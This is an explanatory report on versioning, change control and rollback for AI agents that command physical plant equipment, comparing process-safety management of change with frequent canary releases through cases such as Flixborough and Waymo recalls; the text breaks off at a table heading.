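# Deploying, updating and rolling back AI agents that control physical equipment

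## What changes when an AI agent commands physical equipment

An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions its developers have connected to it. Most agents use their tools to search files, edit code or send messages. Some now have tools that control pumps, valves, robot arms, lasers and laboratory instruments, so their commands produce motion, heat, flow or pressure.

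The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines operational technology (OT) as programmable systems that "detect or cause a direct change" in the physical environment, such as factory controls, transport systems and building automation. Plants have used OT for decades, and their working practices assume that a program gives the same output for the same input and changes only when an engineer changes it. An agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, can break both assumptions.

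### The layers between an agent and a pump

For example, an agent at a plant might manage a 500-litre tank that already holds 150 litres. The agent commands a transfer of 300 litres of caustic solution, a strong alkali that burns skin and eyes, at 20 litres a minute. The transfer should take 15 minutes and leave 450 litres in the tank.

Several layers of equipment stand between that order and the liquid. The bottom layer consists of sensors and actuators. A sensor, such as the tank's level gauge, turns a physical quantity into a signal, and an actuator, such as the pump's motor, turns a signal into a physical effect. The next layer is a local controller, usually a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller. It runs a fixed program that reads the sensors and adjusts the actuators many times a second. Here it holds the flow at 20 litres a minute and stops the pump once the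 ordered amount has gone through. Above the local controller, a supervisory system gathers readings from many controllers, shows them to operators, raises alarms and passes targets down. The agent sits above all of these. It reads the plant's data and sends an order much as an operator would, and the local controller runs the pump.

The independent safety layer sits beside this stack. It is simple protection outside the agent that can block or stop an action whatever the agent decides. In the example, it is a level switch that stops the pump when the tank reaches 480 litres, which is 30 litres above the intended level and 20 below the brim. If the controller failed to end the transfer on time, the switch would trip a minute and a half later, one minute before the caustic would overflow.

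Engineers often number the layers by the Purdue model, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies, states that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. An agent that orders a caustic dose therefore brings an LLM's output much closer to the plant floor than usual.

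How closely an AI agent should control equipment depends partly on speed. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) place the LLM at the supervisory level, outside the fast control loops. They consider LLMs unsuitable as direct controllers because a model whose output is partly random may invent a component name or ignore an actuator's limits. A batch job that can wait tens of seconds for each decision can use an LLM on a distant server, but a process that needs a response within milliseconds cannot.

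### The parts of an agent that need a version

The word "agent" covers several pieces of software. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separates the harness from the tool server at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The harness feeds the model and passes on its tool calls. The tool server turns a call such as "take a fine scan here" into instrument commands. Each part in the table below, including these two, can change while the others stay the same. The right-hand column gives a change to each part that could spoil the caustic transfer.

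| Part | What it does | A change that could spoil the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Picks the next action | A new model takes "top up to 300 litres" to mean "add 300 litres" |
| Hosted model | Does the same from a vendor's server | The vendor alters the model, and nobody at the plant has touched anything |
| Prompt and written procedures | Give the agent its standing instructions | An editor deletes the line about checking the level first |
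| Tools and permissions | Set which equipment the agent can reach | A new tool opens a second pump on the same tank |
| Limits | Cap what the agent may order | An engineer raises the largest permitted transfer to 400 litres, enough to overfill the tank |
| Device drivers | Translate commands for one make of device | A new driver takes 300 as US gallons, about 1,136 litres |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier work | A saved note supplies last week's tank level |
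| Harness | Runs the model and passes on its calls | A new retry rule sends an unanswered order again |

Cloud-hosted models are harder to manage because, as Vyas and colleagues warn, they "may still change without notice" even when the provider gives them version numbers. They advise plants to specify a fixed model version by its identifier and log that identifier with every decision. They also expect updates to break the format of the model's output more often than they damage its reasoning. Format errors are easier to handle because software can catch a malformed command automatically.

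The model controlling a plant can also change unintentionally. Du and colleagues suggest that a harness might switch to a local model when it can't reach the preferred one, and that it should tell the user or ask for approval. Without either step, a network fault at night could leave a different model controlling the pump without the operators knowing.

An agent's memory changes as it works, without a release. The Argonne group therefore lets an agent propose lessons from its sessions but gives them no authority until experts have evaluated, approved and versioned them. Code that agents write for themselves can also change without a release. In a test at the quantum-computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that brings a laser back to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help, according to Anthropic, whose software connected the agent to the laser. A controller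 like that keeps running after the agent has finished reasoning, so it needs a version number as much as the model does.

The Argonne group has repeatedly swapped models, harnesses and written procedures without changing the instrument-control code, and considers this separation the decision that has helped most consistently. But it also makes changes harder to track, because the control code can stay identical for a year while the agent commanding it changes many times. An "agent version" label is useful only if it identifies the model, harness, written procedures and control code together.

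### Why software undo does not carry over to matter

When an update to ordinary software goes wrong, the operator usually rolls back to the earlier version and restores any damaged data from a backup. At an industrial plant, rolling back an agent restores its earlier software but does not undo what the faulty version did to the contents of a tank.

In *The Transaction Concept*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1981) described how a database can make a group of steps all-or-nothing. One way is to log changes so that the system can restore the old values after a failure. Gray then sorted actions by whether they need to be undone and whether they can be. Operations on temporary files need no undoing. Conventional database changes are "protected", which means that the system can and must reverse them if the transaction fails. "Real" actions cannot be undone once they have happened, and Gray's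 examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray added drilling a hole in a piece of metal.

The only remedy for a real action is compensation, a further action that makes up for the first. A company that has underpaid someone can simply pay the difference, but compensating for a physical action is harder and takes another physical action, which has its own hazards. Suppose the agent chose the wrong tank, and 180 litres of caustic went in before anyone noticed. Pumping 180 litres out at the same rate takes nine minutes and requires an empty vessel that can hold caustic. The liquid pumped out is a mixture of the caustic and the tank's original contents. If the tank held acid, the two have already reacted and given off heat.

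Physical work also takes time, and the agent's software can change before the work is finished. Du and colleagues describe measurements that last minutes or hours. Their harness can send the model an interim message that the job is still running, then deliver the result later. During the 15-minute caustic transfer, an operator could replace the agent with a new version, which would take over a running pump that the old version had started.

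Now suppose that the network link between the agent and the local controller drops nine minutes after the order, and the controller's program stops the pump. At 20 litres a minute, the pump should have added 180 litres, bringing the tank to about 330, which is 120 short of the target. The true figure may differ, since the pump may have started late or run slow. If a database transaction failed at this point, the database would return to its starting value, the equivalent of 150 litres, but the tank stays at about 330.

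The transfer is now an interrupted action, because the agent ordered it and the link broke before anyone confirmed that it had finished. Its outcome is also unknown to the agent. The agent has a record of the order and perhaps a last level reading, but neither shows how much caustic went in afterwards or whether the pump is still running.

Even with the link intact, an agent may misread what has happened. When researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had Anthropic's model Claude work with protein samples, foam in the samples caused errors that rewriting code could not fix. According to Anthropic, the researchers had to guide the model to see a physical failure where it might have looked for a software bug.

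Stopping the pump did no harm in the caustic example, but that depends on the process. If the controller had been circulating cooling water around a reactor that generates heat, stopping the pump would have let the temperature climb. A robot arm that loses power may drop its load. Engineers call the equipment condition that keeps the hazard under control the safe state, which can be "keep cooling" or "hold still" as well as "off". So a plant that withdraws an agent needs fallback control, meaning a conventional controller or a human operator ready to take over, and it needs to decide in advance what the fallback will do with a half-finished job.

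### How far agents have reached real equipment

By late 2026, agents command real equipment in some plants and laboratories, mostly for narrow jobs. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) installed several agents that directly control the removal of acid gases. They were trained on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and are not LLMs. The vendor's initial figures show 10% to 15% less use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. LLM agents have had more limited roles. At the Advanced Photon Source, they launch scans on individual instruments, but on the accelerator, which every instrument depends on, Du and colleagues report that most of the deployment can only read data and that commands are limited to well-defined measurements. Laboratories with early access to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a common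 driver format that Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, dates to an August preview, have put agents in charge of liquid handlers, robot arms and lasers. Much of the research still relies on simulation. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tested its agents on nine production tasks in a simulation of a real six-module factory. The physical tests in the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) include drones, a small robot arm and a greenhouse with live plants. *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an MIT Technology Review Insights report sponsored by the software vendor AVEVA, quotes an industry survey in which 66% of manufacturers were using or planning to use agentic AI in their operations. That figure combines plans with current use and does not show how many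 agents can control equipment. AVEVA's product chief, Rob McGreevy, expects AI to stay mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, even though his company sells such software.

### Three views of what should keep the plant safe

The people who deploy these agents come from different trades and rely on different safeguards. Process-safety engineers use management of change, a written procedure by which a plant reviews and authorises a change before making it. The plant-change view is that a new agent version is a change like any other and goes through the same procedure. Software developers are used to releasing small updates often, watching the results and rolling back automatically when something looks wrong, and the frequent-release view is that agents in a plant should be updated the same way. Others would rely on independent limits at the equipment, such as the level switch at 480 litres,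 which work the same way whichever version of the agent is running.

A plant could use all of these at once, and the disagreement is over which it should rely on most. That disagreement is sharpest on a few practical questions. How much can anyone verify before the agent first controls the pump? Should an update go through the same steps for an agent that controls a caustic tank as for one that controls a microscope? What does withdrawing a bad version restore, and which records will show what that version did? If the link comes back after the ninth minute, may the pump restart without a person's consent? And what should the agent do if it cannot tell whether the last 120 litres are in the tank?

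## The view that an agent is a plant change and needs plant change control

Process-safety engineers, who work to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, would put a new version of the caustic-transfer agent through management of change, as they would a new pump.

Supporters of this view argue that an overfilled tank does the same damage whether a worn valve or a reworded prompt caused it, so a small edit can be as dangerous as a large one. People who propose a change are usually busy solving some other problem, which makes them poor judges of the risks the change brings. Because nobody can undo a chemical burn, the review has to come before the change. Engineers learned much of this from accidents, including one they still study 50 years later.

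### The Flixborough explosion

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the east of England, made a raw material for nylon. One part of the process passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, through a chain of six reactors. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, which had a crack about six feet long. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. Workers had finished the pipe assembly by the evening of 29 March.

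The connection was a difficult piece of engineering, but according to the official inquiry, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), nobody at the meeting seems to have thought of it as more than a "routine plumbing job". The two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe between them had to bend, and it was joined to them by flexible bellows at each end. Under pressure, a bent pipe pushes bellows sideways, a load they are not designed for. Engineers checked that a straight pipe of the same width could carry the flow and hold the pressure, but did no calculations for the bent one. They drew the pipe only in chalk on the workshop floor, and did not consult the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly ruled out this arrangement without proper support.

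The bypass held for two months. On 1 June it was exposed to higher pressure and temperature than before, though no higher than careful operators could be expected to allow. It ruptured and released a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 28 people on the site, injuring 36 others there and damaging 1,821 houses. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a magazine retrospective, reports calculations that the bellows would very probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the 11 bar at which the relief valve was set to open to protect the plant from excess pressure.

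Process-safety engineers consider the two months without incident important. The bypass worked every day under normal conditions, but this did not show how it would behave outside them. An agent version could likewise complete hundreds of correct transfers before it first encounters a faulty level gauge.

The inquiry concluded that the managers' wish to restart led them to overlook the danger, though it found no evidence that the company put production before safety. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the remaining senior staff were chemical engineers who could not recognise what the inquiry considered a simple mechanical problem. The inquiry's main recommendation was that any modification should meet the same standards of design, construction, testing and maintenance as the original plant.

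An earlier change had gone unnoticed. Staff had sprayed the reactor with cooling water to deal with a small leak, and nitrates in the water had cracked the steel. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, another article in the magazine's anniversary series, uses this to show that a plant must recognise a change before it can review it. Mundy adds that even a formal review might have missed the danger unless both a chemist and a corrosion specialist took part. A vendor's change to a hosted model is just as easy to miss, and if nobody at the plant notices it, nobody will file a change request.

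### What the US rule requires

OSHA (1992), the federal workplace-safety regulator, made management of change a legal duty for many US plants through a rule on highly hazardous chemicals that took effect on 26 May 1992. The current text of the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under the title *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

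Paragraph (l) requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes. It applies to the chemicals that a covered process uses, to its equipment, technology and operating procedures, and to any alteration of the site that affects the process. Before any such change, the employer must address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
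- the time period needed for the change
- the authorisation it requires

The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the changed part of the process starts up, and update the plant's safety information and operating procedures if the change makes them out of date.

Non-binding guidance attached to the rule lists "computer program revisions" among the equipment changes that need this treatment. An agent's model, harness and drivers are all computer programs, so the guidance fits them reasonably well, although OSHA issued the rule decades before LLMs were used to control equipment. Under the guidance, operators may adjust the process freely within its established limits, but need a reviewed and approved change to go beyond them. By that logic, replacing the agent's model needs a change request, but the agent's 300-litre order doesn't if it falls within the plant's limits.

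Paragraph (i) adds a second check, the pre-startup safety review. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that construction and equipment match the design specifications, that adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, and that every worker who operates the process has finished training. The employer must also confirm that a new facility has had a hazard analysis and its recommendations have been resolved, or that a modified facility has met the management-of-change requirements.

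The second check, a pre-startup review, applies to fewer changes than the first. A modified facility needs one only if the change is significant enough to alter its process safety information, a file that covers such things as chemical hazards, safe operating limits, piping diagrams and safety systems. A new model version might not alter that file. The plant would then still have to manage the change under paragraph (l), but could skip the review without breaking the rule. A plant that took the plant-change view seriously would hold the review anyway, or add the agent's version and permissions to the file so that changing them would require a review.

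The rule also does not cover a caustic soda tank standing alone, because caustic soda is not on its list of hazardous chemicals. It can cover a tank connected to a covered process, because it treats interconnected vessels as one process. At Flixborough, for example, caustic soda solution was fed into the cyclohexane stream to neutralise acids. Where the rule does not apply, a plant would adopt the procedure by choice or under other rules. In Britain, the national safety regulator's guidance, HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, lists good practice that covers modifications to procedures as well as to plant.

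### Changes that affect the safety system

Separate requirements cover safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves or switches that bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. A simple example is the level switch at 480 litres and the circuit that stops the pump. The international standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, first published in 2003 and revised in 2016.

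Under the 2003 edition, engineers who want to modify a safety system must first analyse how the change would affect safety. If it would affect safety, they return to the earliest design phase that the change touches and work forward from there. Nobody may begin the work without authorisation. The plant keeps a record of the reason for the change, the hazards involved, the approvals, and the results of tests showing that the change works and tests showing that it has not harmed the unchanged parts.

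These requirements can be relevant to an agent even though it sits outside the safety system. A note in the same edition advises engineers to review changes to ordinary controls and operating conditions too, in case they affect how often the safety system has to act. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a report explaining the revision, confirms that change management includes changes that affect the requirements on an existing safety system.

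A new agent version can make the caustic tank more likely to overflow even if the level switch is unchanged. As a rough calculation, suppose the switch fails to stop the pump one time in 100. If the old version orders too much caustic once in ten years, the tank should overflow about once in 1,000 years. If the new version makes that mistake once a year, the tank should overflow about once in 100 years, which is ten times as often.

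Engineers can easily approve such changes without checking whether they affect safety. *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, published by ABB, which sells safety systems, gives the example of operator screens. Plants usually treat a new display as unrelated to safety, but different colours or alarms can slow an operator's response to an emergency. ABB recommends assessing every change to a safety system or a critical interface, because only an assessment can show whether the change affects safety. An agent that words its warnings differently after an update could slow operators in the same way.

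### A change request for the caustic agent

The guidance attached to the US rule lists the fields of a typical change form. The table below shows them filled in for an imaginary update from version 4 of the agent's model to version 5.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description and purpose | Replace model version 4 with version 5. Harness, prompt, tools, limits and drivers stay the same. Version 5 should handle ambiguous requests better, such as "top up to 300 litres". |
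| Technical basis | Test results for version 5 on past transfers and on deliberately confusing requests, with version 4's results beside them. |
| Safety and health | Too large an order: the level switch stops the pump at 480 litres. A repeated order: 30 more litres enter before the switch trips. The wrong tank: the switch gives no protection if that tank has room, and caustic reacts with acid and gives off heat. |
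| Operating procedures | The operator confirms the tank and the amount before each transfer. |
| Maintenance, inspection and testing | A technician tests the level switch before version 5 starts. |
| Piping diagrams and electrical classification | No change. |
| Training and communication | Every shift learns what has changed and practises taking over the transfer by hand. |
| Pre-startup inspection | An engineer checks that the installed model's identifier matches this form and that the agent can reach only the approved pump. |
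| Duration | Temporary, for 30 days. The plant then approves version 5 permanently or returns to version 4. |
| Approvals | Operations, maintenance and safety managers, and an engineer who understands the model. |

Most of the form is easy to complete, and completing it is useful. Filling in the safety entry shows that the level switch does not protect against using the wrong tank. Version 4 had the same weakness, and the plant may never have written it down. The operating-procedures entry then provides a partial remedy.

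The technical basis is the difficult field to fill in. For the Flixborough bypass, an engineer could have calculated the forces on the bellows and compared them with the manufacturer's limits. No comparable calculation exists for a language model's choice of tank, so the entry has to rely on test results, which cover only the situations somebody thought to test.

The duration field deserves more attention than it usually gets because, according to the guidance, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent without a time limit. Plants must therefore review temporary changes like any others, and use the same procedure to make sure everything is returned to its original condition afterward. If the reviewers approve version 5 of an agent for 30 days and approve the return to version 4 on the same form, an operator who dislikes what version 5 is doing can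 withdraw it at once without filing a new request.

### Can a new model or prompt be a replacement in kind?

The US rule exempts one kind of change from change control, the "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". For example, a plant doesn't need change control to replace a worn-out pump with one that delivers the same flow at the same pressure and resists caustic equally well.

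A few changes to an agent clearly qualify as like-for-like replacements. When a server fails, for example, engineers can load the same model file, prompt and settings onto an identical machine, much as they would replace a pump with an identical one.

A new model version is different, because engineers can't fully specify what the plant needs from it. They could specify the format of the agent's orders, the response time and the largest permitted transfer, and version 5 might meet all three. But the plant also relies on the agent to choose the right tank and to notice when a level reading makes no sense, and nobody can write down the correct decision for every situation. Two models can meet the same written specification and still make different choices in the same situation. It is therefore safer to treat every new model version as a change, even if its vendor describes it as a minor update.

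The specification arguably need not cover good judgement if other equipment catches every dangerous order. The agent's job would then be narrow enough to specify, and a new model could count as a replacement in kind. But the level switch in the example catches only overfilling. The plant would need a separate protection against each of the other errors on the form before it could treat a new model that way.

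Rewording a prompt is more like revising a procedure than replacing a part, and the US rule covers changes to procedures. Correcting a spelling mistake in an operators' manual is harmless because a trained operator knows what the writer meant. A language model will usually interpret the text correctly too, but small differences in wording can change its output in ways that are hard to predict. Prompt edits should therefore go through change control, though some may qualify for a shorter review. The US guidance suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough when the impact of a change is "minor and well understood". Correcting a unit label might meet that standard, but deleting the instruction to check the level first would not, even though it is a one-line edit.

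### What the 2025 guidance adds

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 applies much of this thinking directly to AI. The agencies want plants to integrate an AI system as they would any new OT system, which includes testing it for safety effects such as delays. Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment and move to more realistic setups with real hardware. The system should enter production only after sufficient testing there, and testing should continue in production.

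The agencies' advice on existing change procedures covers only "more passive" systems, which make recommendations. Engineers can put each recommendation through the plant's usual change process, so a person reviews it before anyone acts on it. That procedure would not work for an agent that orders several transfers a day, and the agencies do not suggest it. For AI that directly influences control, they urge caution because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and they recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop. Where AI rewrites control logic, they want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to create points where a person can intervene.

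The agencies also advise plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's output falls below performance or safety requirements. For the caustic agent, a plant might return control of transfers to the operator if two transfers in one week ended more than 10 litres from the intended level. The change form is a good place to record this threshold, since the reviewers can agree on it before anyone has a stake in keeping the new version running.

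The guidance is blunter about LLMs, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Choosing how much caustic to transfer is arguably an operating decision, with the safety decision left to the level switch. But that distinction holds only while the switch protects against the hazard in question, and it does not protect against a transfer to the wrong tank.

The guidance is voluntary and imposes no legal requirements. It supports the plant-change view as expert opinion, without evidence that plants following it have had fewer accidents with AI.

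### Slow reviews, formalities and unpredictable effects

Critics of plant change control most often complain about delay, and its supporters partly agree. Mundy warns that an inefficient procedure may hold up safety improvements or lead people to bypass it. The problem is worse for agents because their developers may want to correct a prompt several times a week.

Plants already have ways to speed up change control. They can use checklists for minor changes and approve in advance a return to the old version. Some also have an emergency route, which allows a quick decision followed by a full assessment at the first opportunity. Mundy accepts this if the quick version keeps the core of the normal procedure and somebody competent is always available to decide. The second condition is hard to meet at a plant that runs all night without its full engineering staff. Delay can also be useful. The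 Flixborough inquiry believed that if the managers had kept the plant shut for several days to inspect the other reactors, the engineers would have had time to notice at least some of the problems with the bypass.

These answers are convincing for a plant that changes its agent a few times a year. They are weaker for a team that relies on constant small corrections, because known faults stay in operation while their fixes wait for review.

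A review can also be quick but useless. IEC describes a "checklist mentality", in which project teams tick off documents without checking that the contents are good, and Mundy writes that signatories need to treat their role as more than a bureaucratic exercise. The usual remedies are to use a database that accepts signatures only from people with the right competence, bring in reviewers who are independent of the proposer, and match the approver's seniority to the remaining risk. Managers can also track how many temporary changes have passed their end date and how many permanent ones still have unfinished work after six months.

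These measures don't help if the reviewers cannot understand the change. Flixborough had experienced managers, but nobody with the right training and authority. Today, a plant's operations, maintenance and safety managers could easily approve a new model in good faith even though none of them knows how language models fail.

The hardest objection is that paragraph (l) assumes an employer can work out a change's impact on safety and health beforehand. That is realistic for a pipe or a valve, but retraining a model can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update, and nobody can list all of those effects.

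Process-safety engineers can answer that a hazard analysis can start from the orders the agent is able to send, without predicting which ones it will choose. US guidance already allows something similar for batch plants. One generic analysis of a representative batch may cover many recipes if the variations are small and the plant has documented the chemistry across the full range. A plant could analyse every transfer the agent's permissions allow, from the smallest to the largest, into every tank it can reach. If software outside the agent enforces those permissions, a new model cannot send an order the analysis left out. Reviewers would repeat the full study only when somebody widened the permissions.

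This works well for identifying the harm that a new version could do, but it does not show how often that version will choose a bad order from those available. In the level-switch calculation, that frequency made a tenfold difference to the risk of an overflow. The reviewers can estimate the frequency only from testing the new version or from operating it, and both kinds of evidence are limited when the version is new.

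## The view that frequent small releases with automatic rollback are safer

Release engineers, who move software from development into live use, agree that nobody can tell in advance how often a new version of an agent will choose a bad command. They would find out by giving it a small share of the real work, watching it closely and taking the work back at the first sign of trouble. They argue that a team that can do this easily should release small changes often rather than hold them for a long review.

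### Why small, frequent changes might be safer

Faults are easier to diagnose when each release is small. Suppose one update to the caustic agent contains ten changes, and transfers then begin to stop at the wrong level. An engineer has to consider all ten changes, plus 45 pairs that might cause trouble only in combination. If the plant had released the changes one by one, the engineer would suspect the latest first, and could withdraw it and keep the others. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software teams, advises them to make each change as small as possible, partly because small changes are easier to recover from.

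Slow approval also carries risk. Suppose operators discover that the agent takes "top up to 300 litres" to mean "add 300 litres", and a developer corrects the prompt the same afternoon. At three transfers a day, the agent would make 63 more transfers with the faulty prompt during a three-week review. Under management of change, reviewers treat the current version as the safe choice until somebody justifies the new one. That is reasonable for a pipe that has held for years, but less so for an agent with a known fault.

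The harm a bad version does depends on how often it makes mistakes, how much of the work it handles and how long it runs. Release engineers can limit its workload and running time without understanding the model.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance on running online services, reports that new software and changed settings trigger most of Google's incidents. Google still recommends releasing as quickly as a service's reliability targets allow, because releases also deliver bug fixes and security patches.

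Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives similar advice for AI agents. *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* presents daily deployment of improved behaviour as a goal, with automated tests before each release. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* warns against assuming that prompt edits are low-risk just because they involve no code, and process-safety engineers would agree. Both documents are recommendations from a company that sells the tools for following them, and neither reports failure rates.

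### How a canary release works

The standard technique is the canary release. Engineers give a new version a small share of the work for a limited time and compare it with the old version, which handles the rest. Suppose a company runs 200 identical caustic tanks, each with its own pump and level switch, and wants to replace version 4 of the agent with version 5.

1. Engineers run automated tests on version 5. For agents, AWS adds tests of behaviour, such as how often the agent picks the right tool, and a poor score blocks the release.
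2. They name the version to return to. AWS recommends one that the team has explicitly marked as good, because the most recent version may be only an hour old.
3. They choose what to measure and write down the rule for widening or reverting. Google suggests a dozen measures at most. Here they might include the gap between litres ordered and litres delivered, and the number of orders that operators cancel.
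4. They give version 5 a small share of the work. AWS suggests starting at 5% to 10%, and 5% here is 10 tanks, preferably ones where a mistake would do little harm. Version 4 keeps the other 190.
5. Monitoring software compares the two groups over the same hours.
6. If version 5 does worse than the rule allows, the software returns its 10 tanks to version 4. Otherwise version 5 gets more tanks, and the comparison starts again.

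Google gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it receives only 5% of all requests, the overall failure rate is 1% instead of 20%. However, a 1% failure rate can look like ordinary noise, so engineers need separate failure rates for each version.

The trial has to cover a representative mix of jobs and last at least as long as one unit of work, which is a fraction of a second for a web page and 15 minutes for the caustic transfer. Google suggests judging the first, smallest stage by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and adding subtler measures as the new version's share of the work grows. It also warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing results before and after, because changes in conditions over time can hide a fault or look like one.

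Automatic rollback handles only failures someone has defined beforehand. *Statement 36*, part of the Australian government's guidance for its agencies, recommends automatically returning to the last stable version after a predefined critical failure and leaving other failures for a person to analyse. AWS wants rollback to take less than five minutes and advises teams to rehearse it every quarter, since an untested procedure may not work.

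There are few published figures on how much canary releases help. According to *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, the navigation company Waze estimates that such releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovich worked at Waze.

### What research on software teams has found

The best-known evidence for this view comes from surveys. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, found that teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a change board, delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval had no correlation with how often changes failed. The book calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review each other's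 changes during development, supplemented by automated checks.

A plant's change reviewers resemble such a board, so process-safety engineers should take the finding seriously. But the finding is a correlation, and it could hide a real benefit of boards if organisations with the most fragile systems are the most likely to set them up.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA measured speed by how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. It measured instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. It then sorted teams into seven groups by these measures and others, such as burnout and product performance. Two groups, together about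 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth".

The survey shows that a team can release quickly and still be stable, but not that releasing faster makes a team more stable. Another 15% of respondents belonged to a group DORA calls "stable and methodical", which released relatively slowly and had highly reliable systems. A plant could sensibly aim to work the same way.

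The survey also provides little evidence about physical harm. It covers software teams, relies on their own reports, and counts any deployment that needs immediate intervention as one failure, whether it broke a login page or caused a chemical burn.

More recent results make the case for speed less clear. In the same survey, people who used more AI in software development reported faster delivery but also more instability, a finding that the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) singled out as unfortunate. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), based on records from the company's own build service, found that only a small minority of teams increased their volume of changes while staying stable. If AI also writes the updates to a plant's agent, the developers could easily produce changes faster than they can check them.

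### The Waymo school-bus recall

Robotaxis are more like plant equipment than websites are, because they can injure people. They also show how well an operator can correct thousands of machines through software updates. The driving system of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is not an LLM agent, but it can also behave unexpectedly after an update.

Waymo describes one such fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. After the update, the software sometimes wrongly classed cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

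Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned them all, so it could update them without waiting for customers to respond. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

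Supporters of frequent releases can fairly point out that a review board might never have foreseen how a new prediction method would affect an older feature. Waymo found the problem in data from the road and updated the whole fleet within 18 days of deciding to do so. But the first known case came only after the faulty release was in wide use, and the fleet update was not finished until eight weeks after that case. The file also describes Waymo fixing the problem with new software rather than quickly returning to the old version.

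Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator. That mistake was outside the software Waymo had updated. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully deployed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur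 Waymo* (2026).

Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones in April and May 2026. It updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November because they had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective actions. Even when a company can update its fleet in two weeks, it can need months of driving to learn whether the update worked.

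On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo made its fastest correction of the year, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and conditions with a high risk of flooding. This did not fix how the cars respond to floodwater. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. A plant could similarly remove a tank from the list that the agent may use while developers work on the underlying fault.

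### Which equipment suits canary releases

Canary releases work best when there are many similar units, failures show up quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse. The table gives rough judgements for several kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | Similar units | When a fault shows | Reversing a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
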